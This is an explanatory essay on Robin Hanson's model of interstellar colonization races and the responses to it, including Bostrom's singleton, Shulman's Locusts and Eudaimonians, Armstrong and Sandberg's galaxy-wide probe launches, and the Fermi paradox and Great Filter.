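Seeds die from internal failures and from collisions with dust and cosmic rays. Hanson found that frontier colonists would spend enormous resources to prevent these deaths. If the death rate per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hard halves that rate and reduces the number launched per survivor from A to the square root of A. Where it takes a trillion ordinary seeds to get one survivor, a million seeds twice as hard would be enough, or a thousand that are twice as hard again. In the worked example, a colony could replace its 22,000 seeds with about 148 that are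 twice as hard, and would break even if each took 148 times the resources.

The colony should keep hardening its seeds until further hardening would cost more than it gains. Hanson writes that, at this point, a one per cent increase in hardness should raise the cost of a seed by at least A per cent. But his equation gives the natural logarithm of A, so the right figure in the example is about 10 per cent, not 22,000 per cent. Since 10 is still large, the error doesn't change his conclusion that hardness is very valuable.

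The model also implies that, with a constant death rate, leading-edge colonists don't launch until growth at their oasis has begun to slow. If resources grew at a steady rate from the start, each year of waiting would let colonists travel the same extra distance, and a long stay would be exactly as good as a short one. If growth were speeding up, each year would add more distance than the last, and waiting would always be better. Leaving becomes the better choice only when growth slows and each further year adds less distance.

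Hanson applied this to our own solar system. According to his 2008 account, the number of early humans doubled every 250,000 years and the number of farmers every 1,000 years, while the industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Because growth has so far been speeding up, colonists with the preferences the frontier selects for would wait to leave until that trend reversed. This applies only if the first colonists already have those preferences or want their descendants to end up at the front. People who want to visit another star for its own sake can leave whenever they like. Hanson also admitted that technological change and attitudes to risk, which the model leaves out, matter more at the beginning than later.

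### How colonists fall behind

Even colonists who follow the best strategy don't all stay at the front. A seed may launch late, or have to fly a little further than planned because the oases are not ideally placed. These delays accumulate, and some families fall behind into regions that others have already reached.

Their problem there is congestion. Hanson writes Q for the chance that a seed lands at an unoccupied oasis, and U for the value a colonist places on a successful landing at a given place and time. He then sets

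U = the largest possible value of G × Q × U(next)

where U(next) is the value of a landing by the next generation. A colonist chooses how long to wait, and how far and fast to send its seeds, with three things in mind: how many will survive, how likely they are to find room, and how good a position they will then have. At the very front Q is close to 1. Further back it falls, because more of the oases have owners.

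Far from where the colonization began, Hanson expects the wave to settle into a pattern that keeps its shape as it moves, like a flame burning along a fuse. Each generation behind the front stays longer at its oasis than its parents did, because it needs more seeds to be sure of finding room. The extra time makes it fall further behind, into worse congestion. If the hardness of seeds is fixed, later generations also send them more slowly. They accept kinds of oasis that the leaders ignored, and devote more resources to finding out which ones are free. Their numbers grow even as they fall behind, since several children of each colony may find homes, compared with one at the front.

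The example above cannot describe this part of the wave because it assumes a constant death rate, which means a risk-neutral seed always does better to fly on towards emptier space than to land in a crowd. No seed would then ever land, which Hanson calls "a nonsensical result". Behind the front, seeds land only where the death rate rises with distance, as it might if their parts wear out.

The model also limits how full space becomes. A colony will not send seeds into a region if it expects less than one of them to find a home. If no oasis can ever produce more than a million seeds, and seeds choose their targets blindly, then at least one oasis in a million must remain empty, and more if many seeds die on the way. Better sensors reduce this fraction by helping seeds find the remaining empty oases.

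Hanson thought colonists who fell far behind would be "in a big hurry to catch up" rather than settle down, if they kept their ancestors' preferences. After thousands of generations at the front, a family would consist of those who cared about being there. In 2008 he added that stragglers would take reckless gambles, giving up a safe middling speed for a chance to go much faster.

Hanson found that nearly all of a colony's seeds should leave an oasis at about the same time. If the launch uses up whatever made the oasis grow quickly, the few who remain have even less reason to stay and want to launch what is left as soon as possible. If growth continues as before, they are in less of a hurry.

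Hanson found that the same colonists would accept any delay for an investment whose returns kept up with the wave. They would spend resources now on a discovery that brought no benefit for a million years, as long as it then helped their descendants at the front. They would be impatient only about returns that arrived too far behind the front to help.

### What burns and what is left

The racers in Hanson's model are under pressure to use more and more resources for settlement, but it doesn't follow that they use everything. The title of his paper suggests a galaxy stripped bare, and many readers have taken it that way. *Against the Empire* (2008), a paper critical of expansionist civilizations, describes an industrial front around a "largely exhausted volume of space" and treats Hanson's scenario as almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilization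 could settle the universe, summarises him as predicting the pressure to use ever more resources.

Confusion began soon after the paper appeared. In January 1999 David Blenkinsop, a list member, asked what the colonists could use up. He considered phosphorus, which living things need, but couldn't see why anyone would destroy phosphorus atoms. In reply, Finney described a probe that takes planets apart to build a launcher billions of miles long, fires off its seeds, and then dies like a salmon that has spawned. But he added that the star and the biggest planets would remain.

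Hanson liked this summary and made it more precise in March. Hanson wrote that most of what lies behind the frontier is useless for getting ahead rather than used up. The colonists do exhaust whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. If seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, for example, a wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and few comets.

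The model gives a minimum growth rate that colonists will accept. In the worked example it is about 37 per cent a year, the growth rate at which the leaders leave. A project that took fifteen years to double the builders' resources, as the industrial economy does, would be far too slow. Enclosing a star to collect its light for billions of years would be worse still. A colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star throughout its 27-year stay would use less than three billionths of what the star emits in its lifetime. To use much more, it would need a quick way to burn the star itself.

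Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash but leaves "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched." His March 1998 abstract may have encouraged the bleaker reading, because in it he predicted large numbers of "used-up oases and crashed seeds". In the July abstract he instead predicted "large quiet regions with vast unused resources." Both can be true, since an oasis that is used up for a racer may still have plenty for anyone who is not in a hurry. Hanson never estimates in the paper what fraction of a star system the racers would consume, so it gives no basis for saying that they would burn most of the cosmic commons.

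Finney thought a second wave might specialise in living on the leftovers of the first, and Hanson agreed that a third and a fourth could follow. In the paper he notes that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at less than 79 per cent of the speed of the first, would have reached less than half the volume the first had, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. A region could therefore be quiet for a long time before the slower colonists arrived. Another list member had objected in 1998 that mutations would produce squatters who stayed behind. Hanson found this plausible but had not modelled it.

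By 2008 Hanson thought some colonists would probably stay. If even a handful of oases kept permanent residents, they would eventually develop those oases and send seeds to the deserted ones nearby, and the region would go "from dead and empty to lively and full." A family could do this without losing its place at the front if it set aside only a tiny share of its resources at oases already far behind. This agrees with the example, in which keeping one per cent makes almost no difference. Hanson had used the quiet region behind the front to explain how a wave might have passed the Sun without leaving obvious traces. That explanation therefore depends on colonists hardly ever settling down.

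### Whose behaviour the model describes

In October 2000 Samantha Atkins asked the Extropians list why everyone assumed that technologically advanced beings would have no compassion. Hanson replied that the outcome depended on whether colonists could coordinate and keep their commitments, not on their compassion, intelligence or foresight. Even if almost everyone is kind and wants a quiet life, the few who want to race will occupy the frontier unless the others can restrain them.

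Hanson wrote in 2008 that a particular colonist might be happy to lose, "deeming the price of winning to be too high." Such a colonist has not made a mistake. A community that settled everything within 1,000 light years of the Sun and then stopped would be absent from the front, but it would hold some ten million stars. It could keep them, since Hanson assumes that taking an occupied oasis is not worth the effort. Hanson and his co-authors made the same point in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), where they called individual motives "mostly irrelevant" to this kind of selection.

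We therefore cannot infer from the model whether a given advanced mind would want to expand. We also cannot infer whether the racers value speed for its own sake or only as a means to something else, because selection acts only on when they launch and how they fly.

The race could still affect regions far from the frontier, because each of them was once the frontier. The first colonists to pass through decide who, if anyone, stays behind, and their choice may determine who lives there for a very long time. But Hanson concluded in 2008 that selection at the leading edge acts only weakly on this choice, so the habits of those who stay could be "somewhat arbitrary". The race might select very strictly for how its leaders travel but have little effect on what most of the galaxy's eventual inhabitants would value.

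## Whether coordination or low costs would stop the race

Hanson's colonists race because nobody can stop them from taking empty oases, and those with other interests lose the lead because these slow them down. Critics have questioned both premises since the paper first circulated. Some thought colonists could make and enforce rules. Others doubted this, but argued that a colonist could care about other things and lose hardly any speed.

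### Punishing those who run ahead

Wei Dai discussed property rights on the Extropians list within a week of Hanson's announcement. Hanson had told him that catching violators would be the hardest part. Dai agreed that distant police would be useless and said other colonists in the same area would have to enforce the rights.

Hanson replied on 23 March 1998 that colonists without property rights already move at the fastest sustainable speed, so any rule that had an effect would slow down those who obeyed it. He called the violators "sooners", after the settlers who entered Oklahoma before the government opened the land in 1889. To catch a sooner, a family of colonies has to exceed the fastest sustainable speed, which means losing more seeds than it replaces. Its losses therefore grow roughly exponentially with the sooner's lead.

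In the worked example, colonies that flew 110 light years at a time instead of 100 outpaced the leaders, but dwindled from 22,000 to one in ten generations. In that time they would close a lead of only about 27 years. Closing a lead of 54 years would require starting with about 485 million colonies.

Dai also imagined colonists shunning the descendants of violators and attacking them wherever they met. Hanson answered that the colonists would have to treat every probe that could not prove its ancestry as an outlaw, and that sooners who stayed ahead might not care. Most of a sooner's descendants would eventually fall behind and could then be punished, but the few who stayed in front would escape, and they determine how the frontier behaves.

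Dai's most promising idea was that colonists with a common ancestor might hold large stretches of the frontier and would respect each other's claims. Dai thought the pressure for speed would then apply only at the borders between these regions, and the interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model.

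A simple calculation supports Hanson. When a faster neighbour pulls ahead at the border, it can spread sideways across the slower region's path. If the slower region advances along a flat front at 99 per cent of its neighbour's speed, it loses its frontier from the border inward at about 14 per cent of its neighbour's speed. A region 1,000 light years wide with such neighbours on both sides would be cut off after advancing about 3,500 light years. A region that gave up even a little speed to behave well could therefore lose its whole frontier, unless its neighbours gave up as much.

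Rules might work better behind the front. Eugene Leitl, who had raised the objection about squatters, expected some squatters to follow the pioneers even without mutations. He thought one squatter's descendants could fill a galaxy in a few hundred thousand years and rebuild its star systems as they went. Hanson wasn't sure how much such machines would mutate.

Squatters would be easier to govern than racers because they stay where their neighbours can find them. Property rights might therefore work across most of a settled galaxy even if nobody could enforce them at its edge.

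### Acting before the first ships leave

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson accepted that a central government might prevent the race if it acted early enough. As long as the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, the government can send richer and more advanced ships after anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, ships sent later have little advantage over those they chase.

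Anders Sandberg's *Space races* gives the condition for overtaking. A ship that leaves d years late at speed v₂ will beat one travelling at v₁ over a distance L if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

Suppose rebels leave at half the speed of light and the government follows a century later. If technology has improved enough for the government's ships to reach 0.8 of light speed, they catch up after 133 light years. If they can reach only 0.51, they catch up after 2,550 light years, and the rebels may have founded many colonies by then.

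In Hanson's model, the colonists best suited to the race wait until growth at home slows, so they would leave just as the government's reprisals were becoming ineffective. To keep control after that, the government would need colonists who shared its aims. Hanson describes an extreme case in which nearly all colonists have the same personality for a million years, and each works to prevent deviation in its neighbours, descendants and future selves.

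A government that could do this would be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, including taxation and who gets which land. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Its inhabitants might live in very different ways and notice it only when they broke one of a few rules. A government of Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

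Bostrom lists preventing a colonization race as one of a singleton's advantages. He cites Hanson's model as predicting that, without a singleton, such a race would burn up the cosmic commons. This overstates Hanson's result, which also depends on varied values and many generations of travel and leaves much of the commons unburned.

Bostrom had made a broader case for control in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He worried that competition among advanced minds could eliminate what people value even if civilization kept growing. Uploaded minds might replace more and more of their functions with standard programs, until nobody conscious was left. Or minds that devoted nothing to play, art or friendship might multiply faster than those that did.

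His remedy was to change which traits lead to more descendants. If minds that work without rest make twice as many copies of themselves as minds that take time off, a singleton could tax the first group or subsidise the second until both grew equally fast. Evolution would continue under deliberately chosen conditions. The policy must cover everyone, because any group outside it could grow faster.

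A singleton spread over light years could not run such a policy by sending orders from the centre. Bostrom's definition does not require central control, because it includes a moral code under which followers should favour each other, and even values that every advanced culture comes to accept. Each colony could carry the rules with it, and the singleton would last only as long as the colonies kept them intact.

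The main danger is a bad singleton. A badly run country may lose ground to its rivals, and its citizens can leave, but neither remedy works if one agency controls everything. As Bostrom puts it, "All the eggs are in one basket." He still thinks a singleton is more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states and international organisations.

Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would have governed for only a small part of the time available. Assadi considers two other ways to avoid a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen. Independent groups might coordinate without a government, or defence might become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If such a future is inevitable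 without one of these three, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. That minimum is 12.5 per cent if world government has a 50 per cent chance and each of the others has a 50 per cent chance when the previous ones fail.

Assadi's example of coordination without a government is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers there agreed to limit licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved to the next one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. Interstellar colonists would find this much harder, because they might learn of a violation only decades later.

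Strong defences would not stop Hanson's race either, since he already assumes that settled colonists can defend their oases and live as they like. Colonists race for the empty oases, which have nobody to defend them.

### Whether distant colonies can keep the peace

Émile Torres thinks colonization would be dangerous even without a race for empty stars. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, Torres (2018) concludes that colonization could make human annihilation more likely. Torres draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought people without a common ruler would live in constant fear of each other. In Torres's view, colonists would evolve into different species with their own politics and religions, and these species would either fight or live in constant fear of attack.

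In an academic paper quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), Torres calls every second of delay "immensely desirable". Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" had treated each second of delay as an enormous loss.

Ćirković (2018), who had earlier written with Bradbury about compact civilizations, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. His strongest argument is that interstellar plunder is not worthwhile. An expedition takes years to arrive, while the defenders can gather their forces at home. If the defenders are losing, they can destroy most of what the attackers came for. There are also billions of undefended stars to take instead.

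This answers the fear of robbery well, but the fear of destruction less well. Hanson allows that long-distance weapons able to destroy an oasis might be within a colony's means even though conquest is not. A colony might use one for fear that its neighbour would strike first. Ćirković ridicules the idea of weapons that destroy galaxies, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release, but destroying a single settled system would take far less.

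He also objects that Torres treats all colonies alike. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, and those to nearby stars take years or decades, which he compares to the delays in ancient empires. Only colonies thousands of light years apart would be as isolated as Torres fears. This weakens the case against settling Mars, but the delays are longest at Hanson's frontier.

Ćirković's claim about motives is less convincing. He expects minds that no longer evolve biologically to leave aggression and territoriality behind, because natural selection produced those traits. But later in the same paper he says a mind that wanted only to make spaceships would defeat one that wanted only to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. This kind of selection does not require biology, and if it can favour spaceship builders, it might also favour the territorial behaviour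 he expects to disappear.

His last objection is moral. People on Earth will also diverge as they redesign themselves, so anyone who would ban colonization to prevent diversity seems to have the same reason to suppress diversity at home. He finds such suppression repugnant and admits that much of this objection may also apply to Bostrom's singleton. A singleton could avoid some of the objection by restricting only weapons and land claims, but it would still need enough surveillance to enforce those restrictions.

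The colonies might still race even if they never went to war, because the undefended stars that Ćirković says make war unnecessary are the ones Hanson's colonists are trying to reach first.

### The Locusts and the Eudaimonians

In a 2012 post on his blog *Reflective Disequilibrium*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, asked how much peaceful colonists with other goals would have to give up to keep up in the race. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.

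Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost as fast as the Locusts, because they could race in the same way until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start building the society they want. The only extra thing their probes would need to carry is an instruction to change course later. A probe already needs a great deal of stored information to navigate and build, so the instruction might add a billionth to its data. Data is a small part of a probe's mass, and Shulman suggested that the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. Over ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which at nearly the speed of light is a delay of about four days.

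The Eudaimonians give up almost nothing until the race no longer matters, whereas the rival in the worked example lost something at every stop by pursuing its other interests.

If space were endless, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal, because the Locusts would slowly pull ahead of their slower rivals and surround them. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than nearer ones, so only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable. The race ends long before such a small difference can decide it.

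The Eudaimonians would still have to burn some resources. Shulman expected them to burn as much as the Locusts wherever doing so noticeably increased their speed, because reaching more stars would allow more happy lives later. The incentive to burn would fall as space filled up. Colonists who settled the last oases would have nowhere further to send seeds, so they could use everything they found for other purposes.

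One reader agreed that patient colonists who controlled much of the frontier at the start could control much of what remained at the end, but warned that this would take great foresight and self-control. The reply was that programming self-control into a probe is not the same as finding a human that patient.

Another reader doubted that anyone would pay to send happiness to places they would never see. Someone answered that a project to launch Locusts would hardly inspire people either, and that starting any large expansion means mobilising huge resources. This seems right if the first launch is expensive, but a small group that could afford it would not need to inspire anyone.

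### How few launches and generations it might take

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how few resources such a launch could require. In their scenario, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. They start with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors powers the mining of material for the next. If each batch takes five years to process, the machines dismantle the whole planet in 31 years, removing most of the mass in the last four.

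The swarm then launches probes directly at every galaxy they can reach. Each probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, plus a rocket to slow it down at the other end:

| Rocket used for braking | Launch speed (fraction of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to supply the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5 | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
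| Fusion | 0.8 | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 0.99 | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into power and that half of this power goes into the probes' motion. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would use between about 900 and 11,000 years of the swarm's power. That is long for a human project but a very small part of the Sun's lifetime.

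After reaching a galaxy, the probes build another swarm and launch it directly at the galaxy's stars. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that two or three generations of probes could settle every reachable star. They contrast this with Hanson's model, where colonists make short jumps and their culture has many generations to evolve.

Selection depends heavily on the number of generations. In the worked example, the rival that keeps half its resources loses about two years per generation. After three generations it is six years behind, while ordinary luck accounts for a difference of about 35 years. With so few generations, even a quite wasteful colonist could do well, so selection would have little chance to remove anyone for having other interests.

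But long jumps work only if enough probes survive them. Hanson assumed in 2008 that no seed could reliably cross a million light years in a single fast voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes can cross billions, because they fly through the emptiest parts of space and fold up to present only one square centimetre to the dust ahead. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

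where d is the distance, A is the area the probe presents, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For their fastest probes, this gives about 31, which they round up to 40. Because ρ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They admit that with this much dust it would be hard to get beyond our own group of galaxies.

Dust is also much denser inside galaxies, where the probes would have to spread from star to star. The dispute with Hanson therefore depends partly on measurements of dust and partly on how well engineers can protect a probe.

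### What racers would still spend

In *Space races*, Sandberg assumed that colonists want to go as fast as possible and asked how much they would spend. A civilization converts part of its matter into energy to launch the rest. If a fraction f becomes probes, they can travel at

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. A civilization that uses half its matter as probes can launch them at 87 per cent of light speed. If it uses only a tenth as probes and the rest as energy, they reach 99.5 per cent. It gets a fifth as many probes for about 15 per cent more speed, so further sacrifices soon bring very little.

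The amount of matter needed is small by astronomical standards. On Sandberg's assumptions, sending a tonne to each of ten billion stars at 96 per cent of light speed would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ kilograms, the mass of an asteroid about three kilometres wide. Real machines would waste some of the energy, but they could draw on the matter in a whole solar system.

When two groups start together, the richer one can send the same probes to the same places and launch them faster. This favours gathering nearby resources first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a rich group makes the mistake of leaving the nearby stars unclaimed. It heads straight for a star 200 light years away at 0.83 of light speed and arrives after 240 years. A poorer group can manage only 0.55 of light speed and would need 361 years, but it can arrive after 214 if it first collects material from the nearby stars. It gains nothing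 if it collects for less than seven years and loses if it collects for more than forty.

Probes can only go so fast before dust and radiation destroy them. Once two groups have both reached that limit, each can still send more probes in the hope that one gets through first. Sandberg calls these probes "lottery tickets" and says they can use up any amount of resources.

In a standard economic model of contests like this, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Two equal rivals will each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend half of it. Ten equal rivals together spend 90 per cent. Low costs do not prevent this waste, because how much each rival spends depends on the value of the prize, not the price of a probe. If the rivals agreed to send one probe each, they would all have the same chance of winning as before but spend almost nothing.

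Sandberg concluded that large-scale settlement need not waste much, but that the rules it begins under matter. Colonists lose the ability to enforce coordination over large distances, so bad rules or none could still lead to major waste.

Launches that take few resources also make it harder to prevent expansion altogether. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group needs only a few probes to escape or spread its values. Because the universe is expanding, a fast group heading for the most distant reachable regions may get too far ahead for any pursuer to catch. To stop this, a government might send "police probes" everywhere first, but it would then have to occupy most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for it. These probes could leave the stars alone, so a civilization might spread everywhere and still consume very little.

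### Copying values faithfully

The Eudaimonians' plan fails if errors corrupt their probes' instructions on the way. Living things make errors when they copy their genes, and selection acts on the resulting differences. Shulman argued that computers can prevent nearly all such errors by comparing spare copies and using codes that detect and repair damage.

A colony can check its instructions for damage by calculating a 256-digit binary number from them and comparing it with the number its founders recorded. A random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving this number unchanged. Sandberg puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at about 10²². If a colony at each star received one copy, the chance that any colony accepted a damaged version would be about one in 10⁵⁵.

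Assadi makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AGI need not die, can repair errors in its stored goals, and could return to an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted.

These methods preserve the wording of an instruction better than its meaning. Over a billion years, a probe told to create happy lives may learn things that change what it counts as happy, or as a life. Moravec's Exes foresaw the effects of redesigning themselves only dimly, and a colony that rewrites its own mind has the same problem even if its original orders are preserved exactly. It could refuse to redesign itself, but it might then fall behind colonies that improve themselves.

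Selection also would not preserve an instruction that does nothing during the race, so its survival depends entirely on accurate copying. A racer that has lost its plan to build a happy society flies just as well as before. Cave fish lost their eyes in a similar way, because mutations that damage sight do no harm in the dark. Shulman suggested that probes could instead carry an order to obey later messages from behind the frontier. This would save space and let the founders correct mistakes, but it would also give control to anyone who could forge the messages.

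Perfect copying does not remove differences in values among the first colonists. Hanson noted in 2008 that selection requires personalities to be stable across generations as well as varied. Faithful copying prevents new variation but provides that stability. If a few of the first colonists are Locusts, their descendants will be Locusts too, and any advantage they have will accumulate for as long as the race lasts.

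Faithful copying can therefore prevent selection only if a civilization settles its differences before anyone leaves, or if the race is too short for those differences to matter. One of Shulman's readers thought it bizarre to dictate a change of values to beings billions of years in the future, because they would know better than we do what they wanted. Copying values perfectly would also preserve the founders' mistakes.

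## What the empty sky shows about expansion

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a civilization could launch probes at every galaxy within its reach using the energy its star puts out in a few hours. Any other civilizations would probably have had plenty of time to do this, since Ellery (2022) reports in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that the average star in the part of our galaxy best suited to life is about 1.8 billion years older than the Sun. Probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about a million years, yet nobody has found any sign of them. People usually call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and scientists were arguing about it long before the Extropians took it up.

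### The dispute over probes

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from elsewhere on Earth now. *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) explains that he saw nothing in physics to prevent travel between the stars. He also did not accept that aliens might prefer to stay at home, because that preference would have to hold for every civilization at all times.

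The physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the argument in 1980 by adding self-copying probes. In *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen*, the Catalan edition of his paper, Tipler (1981) proposed launching the first probes on ordinary chemical rockets at 90 kilometres a second. They would take over 10,000 years to reach a nearby star, but could then build faster probes from local material. If stars are five light years apart, probes fly at five per cent of light speed and copying takes a century, each step takes 200 years and the probes cross the galaxy in four million years. Without faster rockets, they would still need only about 300 million years. Tipler estimated that the first three probes would cost three billion dollars, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme.

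Tipler thought that almost any motive would lead someone to launch a probe. A species that wanted to talk to others, for instance, would do better with a probe than a radio, since the probe could put an enormous Coca-Cola advertisement in orbit around the other species' planet. He also argued that all living things have a dispersal phase shaped by natural selection, so at least some groups in any intelligent species should try to spread, and one successful probe is enough. Since no probes are here, he concluded that we are the only technological civilization in the galaxy.

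Tipler also expected colonists to use everything they reached. According to Hanson, his 1986 book with the cosmologist John Barrow, *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, predicted that a wave of colonization would exhaust material resources. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, compared intelligent life in the long term to "a horde of locusts" and pointed out that nobody has seen a galaxy being taken apart. In that paper, he expected this consumption because he thought survival would require converting ever more matter into energy.

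Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 with their argument that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves, and added that the loss of aggression must reach "every individual within the civilization". They also argued, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), that people who did not age could live forever and so would have a great deal to lose on a dangerous voyage. Those who went anyway would die more often, until the society consisted of people deeply committed to staying alive and staying at home. In 1984, Papagiannis based his own case for restraint on the distances between stars, which confine each civilization to finite resources.

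All of them appealed to selection, but they had different contests in mind:

| Argument | Who competes | What removes the losers | Who remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler | Groups within a species | Others disperse and outnumber them | Those who spread |
| Sagan and Newman on weapons | Whole civilizations | War | The peaceful |
| Sagan and Newman on long lives | Members of one society | Accidents in space | Those who stay at home |
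| Papagiannis | Whole civilizations | Exhausted resources | Those who stop growing |

The argument about long lives is conditional on "no initial differential replication", which means that travellers must not have more descendants than people who stay at home. Suppose nine travellers in ten die on the way, but each survivor founds a colony that grows to a million people. Each traveller then leaves 100,000 descendants on average, and the danger of the voyage no longer selects against travelling. Sagan and Newman's conclusion may hold for a society that never founds a colony, but it can't explain why no society ever founds one.

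Their argument about weapons has a different gap. Peaceful civilizations may well last longer, but they can settle empty stars without attacking anybody. Hanson knew of no evidence that the urge to colonize and the urge to fight go together, beyond the fact that powerful groups temporarily do more of both.

Sagan also objected that "the absence of evidence is not the evidence of absence", a line quoted in Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*. Robert Freitas went further in *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) and called the whole argument a "sophism". They had a point about small probes, because a dormant one could easily be sitting unnoticed on an asteroid. Spacecraft have mapped the Moon to a resolution of half a metre, but finding a human-sized object on an asteroid would take images about five times sharper, and there are some 10,000 candidate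 asteroids of just one common type. A civilization that had dismantled Jupiter would be much harder to miss, so the absence of evidence counts strongly against the kind of colonists Tipler imagined.

### How universal restraint would have to be

Hanson (1998) took up the dispute in *The Great Filter*, which appeared the same year as his model of the frontier. He argued that some of our descendants will colonize space if they can, even if most would rather "navel-gaze". A few who want to go are enough, provided their society lets them. Those who would rather stay home may also want more matter and energy for their computers, or want to spread out in case of local disasters.

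Restraint would have to be very reliable to leave a galaxy with many civilizations untouched. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen in our galaxy, and each independently has a one per cent chance of ever launching a self-copying probe. The chance that none did is about one in 23,000. For at least an even chance of an untouched galaxy, each civilization's chance of launching a probe must be below about one in 1,400. Explanations that overlook this commit the "monocultural fallacy", a term used in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) for treating all aliens as though they shared one culture.

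The same reasoning applies within a civilization. In June 2000 Billy Brown, a member of the Extropians list, claimed that replicators could come to dominate a population even if 99.999999999 per cent of it began as voluntary non-replicators. That leaves one replicator in 100 billion, whose descendants would outnumber everyone else after 37 doublings. Finney objected that Brown was assuming the replicators would keep their desire to replicate and that nothing would constrain them. Brown answered that he needed to assume only an environment where natural selection could work. But he conceded much of Finney's point by saying this, because a government that limits copying is one way to stop selection from working.

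Hanson accepted this condition. He thought escaping selection would take worldwide control of childbearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas. Choosing new purposes would not be enough, he argued, because things can spread without any purpose, as crabgrass does. Even if a disaster removed everyone who wanted to colonize, he expected the tendency to return as long as people could still vary. Unlike Tipler's argument, which relied partly on a desire to survive, Hanson's does not depend on what most minds want.

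He overstated the effect of slow growth when he wrote that a million years of growth at historic rates, which he put above 0.001 per cent a year, would exceed the physical limits on computing in the observable universe. At 0.001 per cent, a population would grow only about 22,000-fold in a million years. At 0.01 per cent, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³, so his conclusion holds at ten times his minimum rate, which is still very slow.

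### Where the filter might be

If colonization is likely once it becomes possible, something must usually prevent civilizations from getting that far. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter and listed nine stages in the path to colonization: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and an explosion of colonization. At least one of the transitions between these stages must be far less likely than it looks. If all the unlikely transitions are behind us, we have been lucky, but if one is still ahead, we are probably in danger.

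We cannot find the hard steps by checking which took longest on Earth. Hanson showed this with an example about locks. A burglar has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The burglar almost always fails. In the rare successes, all five locks have to open within the hour, so the last two take about 0.24 hours each, although one is normally ten times harder than the other.

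We are in a similar position, because another selection effect limits us to studying the history of life on a planet where every step succeeded in time. Several major changes on Earth came at roughly equal intervals, as Hanson's example would lead us to expect if they were hard, but we cannot tell from the intervals how hard they were. He estimated seven to nine hard biological steps. Nine such steps, plus the need for a suitable planet and for surviving our present stage, make eleven. If each reduces the chances by a factor of 100, only one star in 10²² passes them all, and he counted about 10²¹ stars in the visible part of the universe.

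He thought most of the filter probably lay in the early biological steps, because scientists understood them least. By the same reasoning, someone who thought we understood alien societies even less could put more of the filter there.

### What a passing frontier would leave behind

Hanson described a colonized galaxy differently in his two 1998 papers. In "The Great Filter" he expected colonists to fill nearly every niche, including backwaters like our solar system, and to enclose stars or take them apart within a million years. In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" colonists racing to expand take whatever supports fast growth and leave vast resources unused. Untouched stars are therefore evidence against colonists of the first kind, but we would expect to see them after a wave of the second kind.

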